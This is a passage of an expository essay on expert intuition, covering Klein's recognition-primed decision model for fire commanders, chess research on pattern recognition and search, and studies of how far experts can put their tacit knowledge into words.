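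The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. The commander went back to the front of the building and saw smoke coming from under the roof. He pictured how the fire must have reached the fourth floor and pushed smoke along the hall. He now saw a different type of situation, in which the whole building was in danger. His goal became getting people out, and the front stairway, which had hardly mattered before, became the main escape route. He called for more crews and began a search. Everyone got out, although the fire gutted the building. He never weighed fighting the fire against evacuating the building, since evacuation was the obvious action once he saw the situation differently.

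A rescue on a highway shows mental simulation more clearly. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the metal supports of a sign below an overpass, and two firefighters were holding on to her. The commander first thought of the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front and she was face down. He imagined turning her over and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He imagined attaching the harness from behind and thought it would strain her back. He rejected a rescue strap for similar reasons, and he could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Finally, he thought of the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which could be fastened from behind. This took less than a minute, and he never compared one option with another.

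The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this kind of choice satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. It suits emergencies because the commander always has something he is ready to do. If he scored every option first, the roof could start to give way before he had chosen one.

Earlier theorists had also described people who consider one option at a time and reject any that falls short of a minimum standard. Klein and colleagues thought this description came close, but they did not see commanders checking options against a list of standards. The difference may be smaller than it sounds. The commander on the overpass imagined the rescue, realized the harness was unsafe, and rejected it. Someone with a checklist would have rejected it for the same reason.

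### What interviews can and cannot show

Klein and colleagues offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of their model, partly because psychologists had shown that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. To reduce this problem, they asked officers to recall what they had seen, heard and thought at particular moments, instead of simply asking why they had acted. They also asked first whether an officer had followed a rule or compared options, and looked for other explanations only when the officer could describe neither. The researchers had expected officers to compare two options, but the officers insisted that they had not compared any, so they were probably not just telling the interviewers what they wanted to hear.

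The commanders could still have compared options without knowing it. Klein argued in his 1993 chapter that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof is on those who believe in the hidden comparison. That is a reasonable reply to someone who insists that every decision must be a comparison, but it doesn't explain how recognition works. If several possible actions competed in the brain and only the winner reached awareness, the commanders would have described their decisions the same way in interviews.

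The 81 per cent figure also depends on which moments count as decisions. The 1985 study included trivial ones, and people have less reason to compare options when the right action is obvious. When Klein's group studied fire commanders again and counted only non-routine decisions, the share based on recognition was 58 per cent for experts and 46 per cent for novices. It was 51 per cent in a study of forest fires and 42 per cent for trainee tank commanders. Design engineers, who were under no time pressure, relied on recognition for 60 per cent of their difficult decisions.

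These figures suggest that experienced people often make even hard decisions without comparing options, but they don't show convincingly that experts do this more than novices. The comparison of expert and novice fire commanders used 48 decisions by one group and 33 by the other, and a gap of 12 percentage points between such small samples could easily be due to chance.

Coding was another weak point, because the researchers did not formally check whether two people would code an incident the same way. Each incident took three to seven hours to code, and they relied on reading and criticising each other's work. A later study by the group did check, and its coders agreed on 87 to 94 per cent of cases. So people can apply the categories consistently, but they could agree on how to code an officer's account even if the account was wrong.

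The study's most important limit is that it examined how commanders decided, not whether their decisions were good. It found that commanders act on the first option they think of, but this does not show that they should. Klein and colleagues noticed errors of judgment in some of the incidents.

### Is the first option a good one?

According to the page *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, the model's most critical claim is that experience lets people think of a plausible option first. This is hard to test at a fire, because nobody can rerun the fire with a different decision, but easier in chess, where strong players and computer programs can rate every move.

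In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) asked players to think aloud while choosing moves. The first moves the players considered were much better than random legal moves. This supports the claim that first options are plausible, but the test is undemanding because most legal moves in a typical position are poor.

A tougher test is whether people's first ideas are better than their later ones. In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed handball players scenes of attacking play and asked what they would do. The players named the first option that came to mind, then any others, then the one they thought best. The first options tended to be better than the later ones, so players who listed more options could end up making worse choices. In *Expertise-Based Differences in Search and Option-Generation Strategies*, Raab and Johnson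 (2007) followed handball players of different skill levels for two years and recorded their eye movements. Again, the first option was often better than the later ones.

Later studies applied this method to chess. Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 players, from club players to grandmasters, on four positions. Players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates and four minutes to settle on the best. They came up with about three moves on average and often went back to their first. Move quality fell from the first to the second and again from the second to the third. Time pressure worsened the weaker players' choices but not the grandmasters'.

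The most recent test gave weaker support for taking the first option. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) gave the same four positions to 92 German players, most of them weaker than the strong players in the earlier study. The German players' first moves were rated slightly higher than their later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raab and colleagues conclude that taking the first option becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill.

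Some of their other results fit poorly with the idea that intuition works by producing a few good options. They had predicted that stronger players would list fewer moves, but stronger players listed more. As support for the idea, they also cite the finding that players kept their first move as their final choice 37 per cent of the time. But players listed only about two moves on average, and someone picking at random from a list of two or three would keep the first one about as often. Experts rated the moves 2.32 on average under time pressure and 2.93 without it, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones.

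Together, these studies suggest that first options are usually sensible and that the best players can often rely on them. They don't show that other players gain nothing by thinking further. Most of the evidence comes from games, so we can infer little from it about how good a fire commander's first option is.

### Two steps that can fail separately

In the recognition-primed model, a decision involves at least two steps, recognising the situation and imagining the action. To the commander, they can feel like a single act of seeing a fire and knowing what to do. The rescue on the overpass shows how each step can fail separately.

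After the crew fastened the ladder belt, the woman slipped through it because she was slender and the belt was designed to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat. Firefighters on a ladder below caught her. The commander later realised that tying a rope to her wrists would have been simpler and safer. He had not thought of it because firefighters no longer used rope as a main rescue tool.

The commander failed at recognition when he didn't think of the rope, and no amount of care in imagining his other options would have fixed that. He did think of the right sort of equipment when he chose the belt, but his simulation failed because he didn't foresee how loosely it would fit. His simulation of the harness was accurate, and tests the next day confirmed that it would have hurt her back. A commander could therefore get better at one step without getting better at the other. In Kahneman and Klein's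 terms, recognition belongs to the fast, automatic System 1 and simulation to the slower System 2.

The model describes the process of recognition itself in much less detail. Klein and colleagues list nine groups of information that commanders draw on, including the smoke, the type of building, the weather and the crews available. They do not explain how a commander gets from this information to the sense that he is looking at a certain type of fire. Chess researchers have tried to explain recognition with chunks, which are familiar patterns that a player stores in memory and recognises as units.

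Being able to divide RPD into steps doesn't mean people should practise them one at a time. Klein argues against teaching the RPD procedure at all, because it describes what people already do. A trainee who has memorised the five steps but has never seen a laundry-chute fire will not get past the first step. Klein would rather train people to recognise situations and give them enough experience to imagine actions realistically.

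## What chess shows about recognition and search

Psychologists know more about how recognition works in chess than in firefighting, and they have tried to separate recognition from search. A chess player searches when she works through possible moves, her opponent's replies and her own next moves before choosing a move.

Chess also has an objective measure of skill, which firefighting and nursing lack. Tournament players have ratings, usually calculated by a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If a player's rating is D points above her opponent's, her expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives about 0.91. Her rating rises when she scores more than expected and falls when she scores less.

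Gobet (2017), in *Three Views on Expertise*, distinguishes people who can demonstrate their expertise by performing from people who have only a reputation for it. Benner's group relied on seniority and supervisors' opinions to pick out expert nurses, whereas chess researchers can look up a player's rating, which depends only on game results.

### What a master sees in five seconds

Adriaan de Groot, the Dutch psychologist on whom the Dreyfus brothers drew, gave players unfamiliar positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. In the results he published in 1946, world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but they turned to the promising ones much sooner. Gobet (2003) reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that de Groot thought Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood more about a position after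 five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory, which the strongest players did almost perfectly. William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated this experiment in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a position from a real game, the master put back about sixteen pieces, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random, and the master did no better than the others. His advantage therefore came from recognising familiar arrangements, not from a better memory in general.

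The players put pieces back in quick bursts with pauses between them. The pieces in a burst were usually related, such as one defending another, and Chase and Simon took each burst to be a chunk. Masters and beginners can both hold only a few chunks in short-term memory, but a master's chunks contain more pieces. Simon and Chase estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. This figure is a rough extrapolation, because nobody can count the patterns in a player's memory.

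Chase and Simon had tested only one player at each level, and their result with random positions did not hold exactly. Gobet and Chassy cite later experiments in which stronger players remembered a little more of random positions too. They explain that random placement sometimes produces a familiar pattern by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will recognize more of these.

To explain how remembering positions could help players choose moves, Chase and Simon proposed that players store moves along with patterns. A player might learn from long analysis that a certain arrangement of pawns in front of a king is a reason to consider sacrificing a bishop. When she sees the arrangement again, the sacrifice comes to mind without the analysis. Simon later applied this idea to experts in general, and wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". He meant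 that a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory that supplies the answer.

If Simon is right, the process behind expert intuition can be broken into parts, even though the expert notices only the answer. But the recall experiments support his definition only indirectly, because they do not show that the patterns a master remembers lead him to good moves. Recall may also depend on more than stored arrangements. In *Knowledge is still power*, Weisberg discusses research by Lane and Chang, who found that among equally experienced players, those with more chess knowledge remembered positions better.

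### How parts could produce a whole

Chase and Simon's chunks were small, but strong players often describe a position as a whole. They may say that it comes from a certain opening or that White is attacking on the king's side. Gobet and Simon developed template theory in the 1990s partly to explain how players get from small patterns to these broad descriptions. A template is a chunk with a fixed core and slots for details that vary. Suppose a player has seen many positions with the same castled king and the same pawns around it, but with a knight on different squares. The king and pawns become the core, and the knight's square becomes a slot.

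A computer program called CHREST implements much of the theory. It learns from a large collection of positions from masters' games by moving a simulated eye around the board. At each stop, it lists the pieces on up to 25 squares. It then runs the list through a branching series of tests, like the questions in a bird identification guide, until it reaches the closest pattern it has stored. If that pattern is incomplete, the program adds to it, and if it conflicts with the board, the program creates a new one.

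After this training, CHREST takes in a new position as follows:

1. The eye lands on part of the board, and the tests lead to a familiar chunk within a few hundred milliseconds.
2. The chunk goes into a short-term memory with room for three. The largest chunk stays there until the program finds a larger one.
3. The chunk guides the eye. If the program knows a bigger pattern with an extra white pawn on a certain square, it looks at that square next. If the pawn is there, the program has recognised the bigger pattern.
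4. If the chunk is a template, the program fills its slots with details from the board.

Gobet and Chassy set the time for creating a new chunk at eight seconds and the time for filling a slot at a quarter of a second. A five-second look is therefore too short to learn even one new chunk, but long enough to fill several slots. This is how the theory explains why a master can take in the details of a position he has never seen before.

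Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, tested whether small chunks were enough to explain experts' recall. They showed players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each, and asked them to recall all of the positions. If a player can hold only about seven small chunks, the extra boards should quickly exceed that limit. Players did recall a smaller percentage of the pieces as the number of boards grew, but experts recalled more pieces than the original chunk theory predicted. The result fits the template theory, but it would also fit any other theory in which experts store larger units.

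Template theory offers a reason why a process with many steps might not feel as if it has many steps. Gobet and Chassy assume that people are aware of what is in short-term memory but not of the tests that put it there. A master would then be aware of one large, familiar pattern and perhaps a plan that goes with it, much as someone recognises a friend's face without noticing how.

CHREST reproduces many details of human performance. For example, its simulated eye rests on each point for 272 milliseconds on average, and the masters' eyes rested for 260. So a process built from small steps can do what masters do in these tasks, but masters may not do it the same way, since a quite different process might match the same data.

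### Are positions stored as wholes?

In *Mind over Machine*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus rejected Simon's chunks, arguing that a player stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole" and that chunks ignore the rest of the board. The objection has some merit, because the same three pawns may protect a king well until the enemy queen comes near. Similarly, a rash was a minor symptom in the invented illness unless the patient also had a fever.

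A defender of template theory can answer that a player learns a larger pattern containing both the pawns and the queen. But the more of the board such patterns cover, the less the theory differs from the view that players store whole positions. The remaining difference is that a chunk can appear in an otherwise new position, which matters because players often reach positions they have never seen before. A master who stored only whole positions would have to recognise each new one as similar to an old one, and the Dreyfus brothers would need to explain what makes two positions similar if not their parts. They first speculated that the brain recognises patterns the way a hologram does, but dropped this idea in the book's second edition. They then considered neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules.

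Masters remember random positions slightly better than weaker players do, which is also hard to explain if they recognise positions only as wholes. A random position as a whole isn't similar to anything in a master's experience, so his advantage probably comes from recognising small parts of it. Recordings of players' eye movements also suggest that they build up their picture of the board one part at a time. Gobet and Chassy accept that strong players sometimes perceive the entire board as a single unit, but they think this unit is built from smaller ones.

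The brothers also objected that a position contains several chunks, which would suggest several moves, and that Simon had not explained how a player settles on one. CHUMP, a program Gobet and Jansen built in 1994, learns which moves go with which patterns in masters' games. When the patterns in a new position point to different moves, it chooses based on how many patterns support each move and how often that move went with each pattern in training. For example, if three patterns support a rook move, one supports a pawn move, and all four pairings were equally common in training, the program moves the rook.

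CHUMP shows that the problem has a solution, but the program played at a low level because it could not look ahead. It did better in positions that called for general judgment than in tactical ones, where a player has to work out exact sequences of moves. In Chase and Simon's theory, however, recognition only brings moves to mind, and the player can then use search to choose among them.

### What speed chess can and cannot show

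If masters depend mainly on recognition, they should still play well when they have almost no time to search. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, examined results from blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 per cent of the normal time. In three sets of tournaments, blitz performance accounted for up to 81 per cent of the variance in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9).

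An experiment by Campitelli and Gobet gave similar evidence. A grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. Gobet estimates that people search perhaps ten positions a minute, which would allow the grandmaster to examine only one or two in ten seconds. But he failed to solve the rest of the problems in that time, and the paper is subtitled "Skilled chessplayers search more and deeper".

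The correlation between blitz and slow chess results shows that the best players at one are mostly the best at the other, but not how much any of them gains from thinking. Suppose three players make 30, 20 and 10 mistakes per hundred moves when rushed, and 15, 10 and 5 when they have time. Their rushed and unrushed results have a perfect correlation of 1, even though thinking halves every player's mistakes.

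Ratings also don't show a general decline in play, because they only compare players with each other. If two opponents both play worse in blitz, one can still win, and their ratings may not change. A high correlation would appear even if recognition and search were equally important, as long as people who had practised enough to be good at one were usually good at the other.

Burns considered search "undoubtedly important". He predicted that taking it away would narrow the gaps between players, though less so among stronger ones, and the tournament results matched his prediction. Search must therefore account for some of the difference in skill between players.

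Blitz also leaves time for some search. Chang and Lane (2018), in *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience to Become a Chess Master*, cite their earlier finding that blitz players make most moves very quickly and save time for the important ones. In a forty-move game with five minutes per player, a player who spent two seconds on each of thirty moves would have 24 seconds for each of the other ten. Chang and Lane also found that stronger players calculated more, and better, than weaker ones.

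### What extra thinking adds

To measure what search adds, researchers have to compare the same players with more and less time. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Gobet and Simon examined Garry Kasparov's results when he played several strong opponents at once and had to divide his time among them. They concluded that he played only slightly worse than in tournaments. The difference was about 100 rating points, enough to lower a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 0.50 to 0.36. That is slight compared with the gap between Kasparov and an amateur, but large for someone trying to stay world champion.

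In 2003, Chabris and Hearst tried to measure the loss more directly by using a computer to count blunders by top grandmasters. They generally defined a blunder as a move at least one and a half pawns worse than the best available. The rapid and blindfold games came from the same series of tournaments in Monaco, and the slower games were between the same players.

| Type of game | Average time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
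|---|---|---|
| Classical | About 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | Under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Rapid, without sight of the board | Under 30 seconds | 7.63 |

Chabris and Hearst took the increase in blunders from classical to rapid chess as evidence that search matters more than Chase and Simon had claimed. Gobet drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that blunders would have increased more if the players had depended mainly on search. The players had less than a sixth of the usual time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders.

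The figures do not settle the argument. Over forty-move games, a grandmaster blunders about once in every five classical games and a little more than once in every four rapid ones. Gobet's inference also depends on each extra minute of search preventing about as many blunders as the one before, but the first few seconds probably prevent most of them. He points out that the computer detected only gross mistakes, and that top players more often lose through a build-up of small ones. The count may therefore miss much of what grandmasters gain from extra time.

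Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012), in *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, compared the move each player first preferred with the move the player finally chose in the same position. They gave experts and less skilled players tactical problems with a clear best move, and used a computer to rate both choices. Both groups chose significantly better moves after thinking longer, on easy problems as well as hard ones. This is better evidence about the value of search than any correlation between blitz and normal ratings. It applies most clearly to tactical positions. The grandmasters in Medvegy and colleagues' study, who faced other positions, did not choose worse moves under time pressure.

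Players stop to think when a position is difficult, so data from ordinary games can give the impression that thinking makes moves worse. The technology site Silicon Canals describes research by the economist Uwe Sunde and colleagues, who found that in more than 215,000 moves by professionals, the faster ones tended to be better. But even Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, spent almost 68 minutes on one move in the 2026 Candidates Tournament, according to the chess.com blog *Science of Chess*. Pacific Standard's *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?* (2016) reports that Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan could often predict errors better from a position's difficulty, measured by the share of available moves that were blunders, than from the player's skill or remaining time.

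Extra time can also be wasted if recognition keeps guiding the search. In 2008, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet gave expert players a position with two solutions, one familiar and one unusual but better. All the players found the familiar solution and then said they were looking for a better one, but their eyes kept returning to the parts of the board that mattered for the solution they already had.

### Playing while doing something else

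Another way to limit search is to give players a second task that competes for their attention. The Dreyfus brothers described an informal trial in which an international master had to add up numbers read aloud to him while he played. He still "more than held his own" against a slightly weaker master. The brothers concluded that an expert can play fluently without time to analyse problems or construct plans. But they did not say how much weaker the opponent was, or how well the master played without the second task.

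In *Working memory in chess*, Robbins, Anderson and colleagues (1996) ran controlled experiments in which players of widely varying strength chose moves in tactical positions while doing a second task. Some generated random letters, which occupies the part of working memory that directs attention. Others pressed keys on a keypad, which occupies visual and spatial memory, or did a task that prevented them from silently repeating words. Preventing silent repetition had no effect. Pressing keys made players choose worse moves, and generating letters had a much larger effect. When players had to remember positions instead, those two tasks impaired them about equally, so choosing a move seems to require more deliberate attention than remembering a position.

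If strong players chose moves by effortless intuition, the letter task should have harmed their play less than that of weak players, but Robbins and colleagues found no such difference. A defender of the Dreyfus brothers could answer that tactical positions are the ones that require calculation, and that the brothers' master won by judging quieter positions intuitively. Gobet and Chassy think this unlikely, because nearly every game between masters is decided by tactics at some point.

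### Did the Dreyfus brothers deny that experts search?

In 2018, Gobet claimed that the Dreyfus brothers denied search and ignored de Groot's evidence. In reply, Dreyfus and Rousse cited the section on deliberative rationality and pointed out that Stuart Dreyfus had discussed de Groot in a 1982 paper, quoting him approvingly on how a master knows at once in which direction to search. They also quoted *Mind over Machine* on how a chess master sometimes "puts calculation in the service of intuition".

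Gobet was wrong to say that the brothers denied search altogether, but he had some reason to think so. His 2017 paper quotes another passage from the same book, where they say that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving" and consists of reflecting critically on intuitions. Someone who read only that passage would not expect a grandmaster to spend half an hour calculating variations.

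Dreyfus's 1982 paper also gives a reason search works in chess. A chess position is objective and complete, so a player who imagines moving a bishop knows exactly what the board would look like. The imagined position is as meaningful to her as the one in front of her, so she can apply her intuition to it in the same way. Dreyfus warned against assuming that experts in other fields also calculate into the future.

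This is closer to Simon's view than the dispute suggests. Chase and Simon also held that a player recognises patterns in the positions she imagines, not just in the one on the board. Gobet built this idea into a model called SEARCH. In the model, familiar patterns help a player look further ahead by supplying moves to consider. They can also let her stop sooner, because she can judge a familiar position without analysing it. When the model has 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's store, templates supply 62 per cent of the moves, smaller chunks 23 per cent and general rules of thumb 15 per cent. Nobody has measured these percentages in a grandmaster.

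The two sides still disagree about how much search contributes. Dreyfus argued that calculation cannot be crucial, since strong masters still perform at expert level with ten seconds a move. This shows that masters with little time are still far better than beginners, which Gobet accepts, but they may still play worse than they would with more time. Moxley and colleagues' results suggest that they play considerably worse in tactical positions. The two sides also disagree about whether recognition has parts, and more evidence about search would not settle that.

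### How far chess generalises

Dreyfus's warning seems right for firefighting. The commander on the overpass imagined fastening the ladder belt, but not how loosely it would fit. A chess player who imagines a move doesn't have this problem, because no hidden fact can change where the piece ends up. She may overlook her opponent's best reply, but she can find it by looking harder. The commander needed to know more about belts, and thinking longer might not have helped.

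Another difference is that chess supplies the cues in advance. CHREST starts from a list of pieces and squares, whereas the captain in the basement fire had to notice that the room was too quiet before he could connect the quiet with the heat. Chunk theory explains how experts combine features already on the list, but not how they come to notice a feature that no one had thought to list.

Search may also help less in tasks that don't consist of clear moves. Dane, Rockmann and Pratt (2012), in *When should I trust my gut?*, compared intuition with analysis in two tasks that they considered impossible to break down, one involving basketball and the other telling real designer handbags from fakes. Intuition did better relative to analysis among people who knew the field well. Moxley and colleagues' experts gained from deliberation because their problems had a best move that a player could find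 by calculating, but judging whether a handbag is real doesn't involve calculating moves.

Even within chess, intuition can be poor in unfamiliar positions. When one player has only a king and queen and the other only a king and rook, the player with the queen can normally force a win, and textbooks treat this ending as elementary. Jansen compared grandmasters' play with a complete database of correct moves. On average, the grandmasters took four times as long to win as necessary, and in many cases they would have got only a draw. One likely reason is that the ending rarely comes up, so even grandmasters have had few chances to learn its patterns.

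Gobet thinks chunk theory has a general lesson for teaching. If expertise consists of many small patterns, teachers can divide the material into small pieces and start with the simple ones. They should also vary the examples, because a learner who always sees the knight on the same square has no reason to form a slot for it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus would instead put learners into realistic situations early on, and Gobet agrees that these are necessary later. His advice follows from the theory, but he describes no experiment comparing the two approaches. He also doubts that skills carry over between fields. He and Giovanni Sala found in their reviews that training in chess or music rarely improves performance at anything else.

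## How much experts can put into words

When people say that expertise is tacit, they may mean that experts leave out most of what they know when they explain their work, or that experts could never put that knowledge into words, even when asked. A surgeon who skips half the steps in a lesson supports only the first, weaker claim, since she may supply the missing steps when asked. Psychologists have good evidence that experts explain themselves badly without help, but the case that some knowledge cannot be stated at all rests mostly on philosophical arguments.

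### Polanyi's faces and Ryle's chess player

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. He thought they rely on the details of the face while attending to the whole. If they focus on the details, they lose sight of the whole, much as a pianist who concentrates on her fingers may lose her place in the music. A list of the details therefore leaves out how they combine.

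Polanyi knew that the police could help a witness describe a face by showing her a collection of noses, mouths and other features to choose from. He argued that she still has to match the pictures to her memory and cannot say how she does that. This is fair, but it leaves only the matching unexplained. With the right help, the witness has told the police much of what she knew about the face.

In the 1940s, Gilbert Ryle argued that skill does not come down to knowing rules, because some intelligent action does not begin with considering a rule. If it always did, a person would have to choose a rule that fit the situation before she acted. She could make that choice intelligently or stupidly. To make it intelligently, she would first have to consider a rule about choosing rules, and before that another, without end. She would therefore never act, yet people do act intelligently.

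Gobet quotes Ryle's example of a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all from memory, but he still plays stupidly because he can't apply them.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that Ryle's regress depends on the false assumption that using knowledge requires a separate act of considering it. Someone opening a door uses her knowledge that turning the handle will open it, but she doesn't stop to think about the handle. In their view, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows the fact that a certain way of riding is a way for her to ride. She must also grasp this way of riding practically, as someone ready to use it does. Critics object that this practical grasp is just the skill under another name.

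Neither side's argument settles how much an expert can put into words. If Stanley and Williamson are right, a cyclist may know that *this* is the way to ride, while showing us, and still be unable to describe it. On Ryle's view, the clever chess player may have stated every rule, because his opponent lacks only the ability to use them. Gobet also cites Winch's point that the English phrase "she knows how to do it" is ambiguous. It can mean either that she can do it or that she can explain how, which French separates as *savoir faire* and *savoir comment faire*.

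### The nurses who were ahead of the blood tests

The best-known attempt to put experts' unstated knowledge into words is a study of neonatal intensive care nurses by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, which Kahneman and Klein describe. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not say how when the researchers asked.

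The researchers used cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice and think about as they work. Their version was the critical decision method, which Klein's group had developed from its interviews with fire commanders. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) used the same method in neonatal intensive care units (NICUs). Each nurse recalled a baby she had correctly suspected of developing a certain disease. As with the fire commanders, the interviewer drew up a timeline and went back over it, asking what the nurse had noticed, suspected and decided at each point. The nurse then described a case in which her suspicion was wrong, and one in which she had missed the early signs or attributed them to another problem.

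Each interview took an hour and a half to two hours. A question about one baby on one night gives a nurse something specific to remember. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, cites research in which people told the same story three and five months after their first interview, though people can be consistently mistaken.

Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019) report in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* that 36 per cent of the cues nurses used in correct diagnoses in the infection study were missing from the medical literature and training materials. These missing cues included poor muscle tone, swelling from excess fluid and what the nurses called "sick eyes". Kahneman and Klein add that a few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse relying on her knowledge of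 adult patients could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and then built a course for new neonatal nurses around them. The nurses there recognised the cues, so the original group had not made them up, but this agreement doesn't show how well each cue predicts infection. To measure that, researchers would also have to count the uninfected babies who show cues such as "sick eyes".

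### Teaching doctors to see sepsis

Militello's 2026 work describes a later project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital that trained young doctors to recognise sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs. The team interviewed 14 doctors, from interns to senior faculty, and collected 23 cases. They found that doctors were using several different ways to judge one important sign, how quickly colour returns to the skin after someone presses it.

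The team turned the cases into six scenarios for a simulated emergency department. They wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice because cold limbs are a sign of poor circulation. They showed changes in the skin on video so that trainees had to interpret what they saw. In one scenario, the patient at first seemed only to have lost too much fluid, and the signs of sepsis appeared later.

Before the hospital adopted the scenarios, 18 doctors each worked through three sepsis cases and one other case. They recognised sepsis in only 19 of 54 attempts. Experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times those of novices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the true difference could be very large or there could be none. The study tested the scenarios and did not measure whether anyone learned from them.

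The evidence that the training works is mostly the impression of senior doctors, who say that trainees have become better at spotting sepsis. Militello also points out that some units whose staff had not taken the course later missed a series of cases. She calls this a natural experiment but admits that nobody can be certain. The units that the trainees did not cover included surgical units, which may miss more sepsis for other reasons, such as having different patients.

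### What experts leave out when they teach

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) measured how much three experts left out when teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open the airway through the front of the neck. Researchers filmed the experts teaching, then interviewed them about the procedure and compared both accounts with a fuller list of steps. While teaching, the experts left out on average 71 per cent of the knowledge a student needed, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. In the interviews, they described about 44 per cent of the steps unprompted and 66 per cent when prompted.

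Three surgeons teaching colonoscopy also left out much of the procedure. They described 50, 30 and 26 per cent of the practical steps, and 43, 25 and 38 per cent of the points at which a surgeon has to make a decision. Zehnder and colleagues estimate that experts usually leave out about 70 per cent of the decisions a task requires, and attribute this to knowledge they have come to use without being aware of it.

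Experts may have other reasons to leave things out. A surgeon might skip a step because she assumes her students know it or doesn't want to overload them in a first lesson. Three experts per procedure is also a very small sample.

These studies can't measure how much expert knowledge is impossible to state. Researchers built the lists of steps by interviewing surgeons, so every item is something a surgeon could state. Any part of the skill that can't be put into words would be missing from the lists, so it wouldn't be counted as an omission. The studies are therefore fairly direct evidence that experts say too little unaided, but they provide no evidence that what experts leave out is impossible to state.

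The missing material does seem to matter to learners. Zehnder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which instruction based on cognitive task analysis had an effect of 0.871 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who received this instruction would do better than about 81 per cent of students taught in other ways. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* examined whether such courses have an advantage only because their designers organise the material better. In its one experiment, the more specific information drawn from experts explained more of the difference than whether it was presented as procedures or as concepts.

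### Does attention spoil a skill?

Polanyi's example of the pianist suggests that people perform worse when they attend to the parts of what they are doing. Sian Beilock, Thomas Carr and colleagues tested this in 2002 with experienced golfers. In one condition, the golfers putted while listening for a particular tone. In the other, they attended to their swing and said "stop" as they finished it. They putted more accurately when listening for the tone.

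In a second experiment, right-footed soccer players dribbled a ball around a line of cones while either listening for a target word or keeping track of which side of their foot had last touched the ball. Experienced players using their right foot did better when listening for the word. With their weaker left foot, the same players did better when attending to the foot, and so did novices with either foot. Since the experienced players' result changed with the foot, the harm from attending to a movement seems to depend on how practised the movement is, not on the kind of person making it.

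In an earlier study by Beilock and Carr, experienced golfers described how to putt in general more fully than novices did, but remembered less about a putt they had just made. They remembered more when they had to use an oddly shaped and weighted putter. This may be one reason the critical decision method works. Interviewers ask about unusual incidents, in which an expert is more likely to have been paying attention and so has more to report.

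Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, doubts that such experiments show that thinking harms experts. In *Thought in Action* (2016), she argues that experts often think about what they are doing while performing well, and that this can help them. A soccer player in a match has no reason to keep track of which side of her foot last touched the ball, so if doing so distracts her, that may tell us little about the effect of thinking about the things she normally attends to. A dancer, for example, might dance better when she concentrates on the line of her arm. Experienced college players are also not elite athletes. These are good reasons not to generalise from these experiments to elite performers, though Montero's own evidence relies heavily on performers' accounts of themselves, and introspection may be unreliable.

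Montero made a stronger claim about chess in a 2011 paper with C. D. A. Evans. According to Gobet, they hold that expert players consciously follow rules of thumb and can always justify their moves. Some rules are broad, such as "control the centre", while others are very specific, such as which square a rook belongs on during a particular attack in a particular opening. But Montero and Evans also say that games between grandmasters are decided when a player breaks a specific rule. Players can easily state such a rule, but they can't work out from the rule alone when to break it.

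Gobet takes a position between theirs and the Dreyfus brothers'. He thinks experts decide using a mixture of tacit knowledge, stated knowledge and search, but justify their decisions with conscious rules and the results of analysis. A grandmaster may therefore give a good reason for a move without fully explaining how she found it.

Even if attention to the parts of a skill spoils the performance, an expert could still describe those parts afterwards. The golfers had to monitor their swing while putting, but the nurses gave their interviews after the baby had been treated. Beilock and Carr's results are a reason not to make surgeons narrate every movement as they operate, but a much weaker reason to think that surgeons can't describe what they do.

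### Dreyfus against McDowell

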